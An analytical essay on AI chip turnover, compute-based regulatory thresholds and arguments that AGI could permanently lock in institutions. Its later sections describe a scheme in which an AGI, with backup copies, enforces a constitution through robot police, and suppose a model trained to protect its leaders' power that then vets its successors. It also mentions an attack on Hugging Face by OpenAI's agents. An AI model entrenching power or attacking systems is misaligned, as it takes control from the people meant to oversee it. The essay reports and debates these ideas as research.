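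OpenAI's creation of a for-profit arm in 2019 comes closest to a case of turnover reopening control. Its leaders wanted to build models that donations could not pay for, but they needed the money to grow rather than to replace what they had. A company with healthy revenue can replace old chips without turning to investors. To become much larger, it may need investors, who can ask for votes or board seats in return. They may not get either, as when Anthropic raised money from its suppliers.

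Users can sometimes get a developer to reverse a decision about a model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company's executives made both decisions, and they withdrew the model again in February 2026.

Companies also do not replace all their chips at once. If a company keeps chips for six years and its stock stays the same size, it replaces about a sixth of them each year. Zeoli calculates that if the stock instead grows by 50% a year, 61% of the chips will be no more than two years old. Even then, the whole stock never comes up for renewal on a single day, unlike a politician's seat at an election.

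Burry's favourite precedent also suggests that a new generation can strengthen an incumbent. In the late 1960s, leasing companies bought IBM's computers and rented them out for less than IBM charged, because they spread the cost over eight years while IBM assumed four. By Burry's account, they were right that the machines would keep running, but rents collapsed when IBM brought out its System/370. The leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80% by 1970. The System/370 can explain only part of that loss, because IBM announced it only in June of that year, after a long fall in the whole stock market. Still, the new generation hurt the companies that were undercutting IBM rather than IBM itself.

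New models create opportunities for people who already have a formal role. For example, each release gives officials another chance to find a problem through the government's voluntary review and ask for a change. A campaign group or small shareholder without such a role gains very little from new models.

### Who can afford the next generation?

Suppose a developer needs $100bn of chips to stay at the frontier, the chips' ages are evenly spread, and prices don't change. The developer must then spend $25bn a year on replacements if chips last four years, or $50bn a year if they last two.

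A company that spends a fixed amount on chips each year eventually has a stock of chips equal to its annual spending multiplied by the chips' lifespan in years. The table shows this calculation for four hypothetical companies.

| Company | Spending on chips each year | Stock if chips last four years | Stock if chips last two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incumbent | $60bn | $240bn | $120bn |
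| Weak incumbent | $35bn | $140bn | $70bn |
| Start-up | $30bn | $120bn | $60bn |
| Large cloud company | $80bn | $320bn | $160bn |

If chips last four years, all four can reach $100bn. If they last two, the weak incumbent drops out of the frontier, but the start-up that might have replaced it can never get there. Faster turnover helps the cloud company, because its rivals' existing chips give them a head start for two years instead of four. Control over the leading models might then pass from a weak developer to one of the richest companies in the world, which is probably not what most people who hope for turnover want.

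Rajgopal distinguishes between replacing a chip and replacing the work it does, a difference that matters when prices fall. If the price of computing halves, the developer in the example can keep the same computing power for $12.5bn a year instead of $25bn. But its rivals can now buy twice as much computing for the same money, so the developer must keep spending $25bn a year to hold its position. Matching last year's leading models is much easier for a challenger than overtaking this year's.

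Buying chips early is also profitable. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 and rented out 70% of the time earned $32,500 after running costs in its first year and $17,800 in its second. About half of its expected six-year earnings came in those two years. Prices were unusually high in 2023, so later buyers may not do as well. But when chips are scarce, a company that has already placed a large order receives them first and can use the early income to buy the next generation.

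Older chips are more useful for checking developers than for replacing them. At $1.30 an hour each, renting 10,000 A100s for a year would cost a public laboratory about $114m. Those chips would not be enough to train a model that competes with the newest ones, but the laboratory could use them to test developers' models if the developers gave it access.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Turnover might still make it easier for governments to control AI, even if it leaves the same people in charge of each company. Whether it does depends on a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission in the 1900s that thought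 the most serious problem with motor cars was dust from unsealed roads.

Callander's race between regulators and a growing industry is a political version of Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge's answer was to favour decisions that people can easily correct, since decisions often turn out to be wrong.

If each generation of AI were a new technology, governments would regularly return to the stage at which change is easy, but they would also lose some of what they had learned. A test that reliably found dangerous knowledge in last year's models may miss the dangers of a model that can act on its own for days. Customers, data centres and political influence, however, carry over from one generation to the next. Governments could therefore face an unfamiliar model from a company that is already powerful.

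### Thresholds that go out of date

Turnover can make a law obsolete if the law uses computing power to decide which models it covers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10²⁶, and several American bills have since used the same figure.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why these thresholds were attractive. For several years, developers improved their models mainly through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. More computing power and data improved the results fairly predictably. Large training runs needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which regulators could track, and only a few rich companies could afford such runs. A simple threshold therefore covered the most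 capable models and exempted almost all other developers.

By early 2025, Caputo thought this period might be ending. One estimate put the world's stock of text at around 300 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Leading models had used only about 15 trillion, but developers were reportedly disappointed with the results of larger training runs. They turned to reasoning models, which use more computing power when they answer a question. Suppose one model takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and another takes 2 × 10²⁵. The smaller model might give better answers if it works on each one for much longer, but only the larger model exceeds the EU's threshold.

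More efficient training causes a similar problem. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year, a model that takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in two years and less after that. New models that are just as dangerous would then not exceed the threshold.

The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Caputo expected the threshold to matter more in practice than this power, because officials have limited time and need a clear way to choose which models to examine. He also noted that the Act left unclear whether models as old as GPT-3 and GPT-2 were "general-purpose". In guidelines of July 2025, the Commission treated 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which includes GPT-3 but not GPT-2. It also counted the computing power that developers use to create artificial training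 data. The guidelines brought the rules closer to the technology without amending the Act, but they did not count the computing power that models use to answer customers.

Caputo thought that if pretraining stopped producing large gains, many more companies might catch up with the leaders, and chips might become easier to get. Regulators would then have to watch a crowded industry. He also described a second possibility, in which developers find new ways to turn computing power into better models and the largest companies keep their advantage. Late 2026 looks much more like the second. The price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose by 38% in the five months to March 2026, and Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $900bn, nearly all of it on computing power.

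American controls on chip exports also depend on computing power staying important, and would achieve little if better methods or data mattered more than chips. If chips still matter, the faster old ones lose their value, the sooner a country banned from buying new ones falls behind.

### When governments revise outdated rules

An outdated rule is more likely to be revised if it annoys someone with influence. When a threshold is too low, it covers small developers, who complain about the cost and ask legislators to raise it. When it is too high, the developers who escape it have no reason to mention the problem. Mahoney and Thelen would call the second case drift, and it can continue until a model outside the rule causes harm. Turnover is therefore more likely to weaken state control unnoticed than to make it too strict for long.

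How quickly a rule can adapt also depends on who can change it. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law, so it could respond fairly quickly to a new training method. California's law requires officials to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027, but the state legislature must still adopt them. A revision may also weaken a rule, as some of the EU's recent changes to the AI Act did.

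Caputo suggests that regulators could instead track the main methods that developers use to improve their models, since there will probably be fewer methods than companies. They could also look for another scarce resource that developers need, such as specialised data, or hire enough experts to cope with a larger and less predictable industry. He acknowledges that rules restricting a scarce resource could help the largest companies keep out competitors, and that a government that learned to monitor AI closely could abuse that ability.

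Broad powers don't go out of date the way precise rules do. The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not mention AI models, so no change in how companies train them can make it obsolete. The Pentagon used a general law on supply chains against Anthropic. Rapid turnover may therefore shift power from legislators who write precise rules to officials who can apply vague ones to anything new. That would make state control less predictable but not necessarily weaker.

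### Could AI make an institution permanent?

The optimistic argument assumes that new technology disturbs old arrangements. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that sufficiently advanced AI could instead entrench them. In their view, AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals perfectly, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals for millions or even trillions of years. They do not argue that this will happen.

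The philosopher William MacAskill explains how it could work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a single dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force forever. It could take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for example by making all military and police robots obey the constitution.
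3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, in case someone destroys one.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

A government could ask an exact copy of the AGI it first put in charge what that AGI meant by a rule. Human institutions cannot do this, because their founders die and their successors want different things. Nobody can ask James Madison, for example, what he meant by a clause in the US Constitution.

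Replacing the hardware would not interrupt this process, because a computer can copy data exactly and correct mistakes. Suppose each stored copy of the data has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. A single copy would almost certainly be corrupted within 1,000 years. With five copies, a machine could compare them every year and restore any that disagreed with the majority. The data would be lost only if at least three copies were corrupted in the same year, and the chance of that happening within 1,000 years is about 1%. More copies would reduce this chance further, provided that the errors are independent and nobody tampers with the machine.

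MacAskill also thinks that technological turnover may end. Once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, no new invention will threaten those in power. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. This is his reply to people who say that any effect we have today will eventually disappear because history has always been full of change.

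Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* uses the term "persistent path-dependence" rather than "lock-in", partly because rulers might always be able to change an arrangement but never want to. It does not express much confidence that the events needed for such persistence will occur, but treats them as likely enough to take seriously.

### Objections to permanent lock-in

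In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson made two objections to an earlier version of MacAskill's argument. He said that MacAskill had not shown how one power could impose its will everywhere, unless a single AI improved itself extremely quickly, which Hanson doubts. He also expected that even a power that ruled the Earth would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. The second objection hardly matters for anyone alive today, since an arrangement that lasted a million years would be effectively permanent.

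In a 2025 paper, MacAskill partly answers the first. He argues that a country could lock in its own institutions without ruling the world, and that rival countries could sign a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it. Each country would need to verify what the other's systems were designed to do, which nobody can yet do reliably. A country that locked in its institutions would also have to survive competition with the others, so this reply makes local lock-in more plausible than global lock-in.

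Some supporters of the argument for lock-in have admitted that it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, wrote in *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing technical argument, but it depends on people being able to give an AGI exactly the goals they want. Otherwise, perfect copying would preserve mistaken goals. Developers are still far from being able to set goals this precisely, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents showed.

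Jedlička criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence to AI and hardly resist. He thinks these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, political movements and new laws. He also expects the United States, China and the EU to take different paths because their institutions differ, which makes one worldwide outcome less likely.

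This is a good reason to doubt any forecast that simply extends current trends, but a weaker reason to think people would succeed in preventing lock-in. Jedlička's examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, and he accepts that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Resistance would also have to come early. If a government's soldiers and police were already machines that obeyed a fixed constitution, mass protest would have much less chance of changing it.

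A company could take a small step toward the system MacAskill describes long before anyone builds it. Developers already use models to help train and test new ones. If a developer trained a model to protect its current leaders' authority, and then let that model decide whether later models were acceptable, each new generation would help keep the same people in charge.
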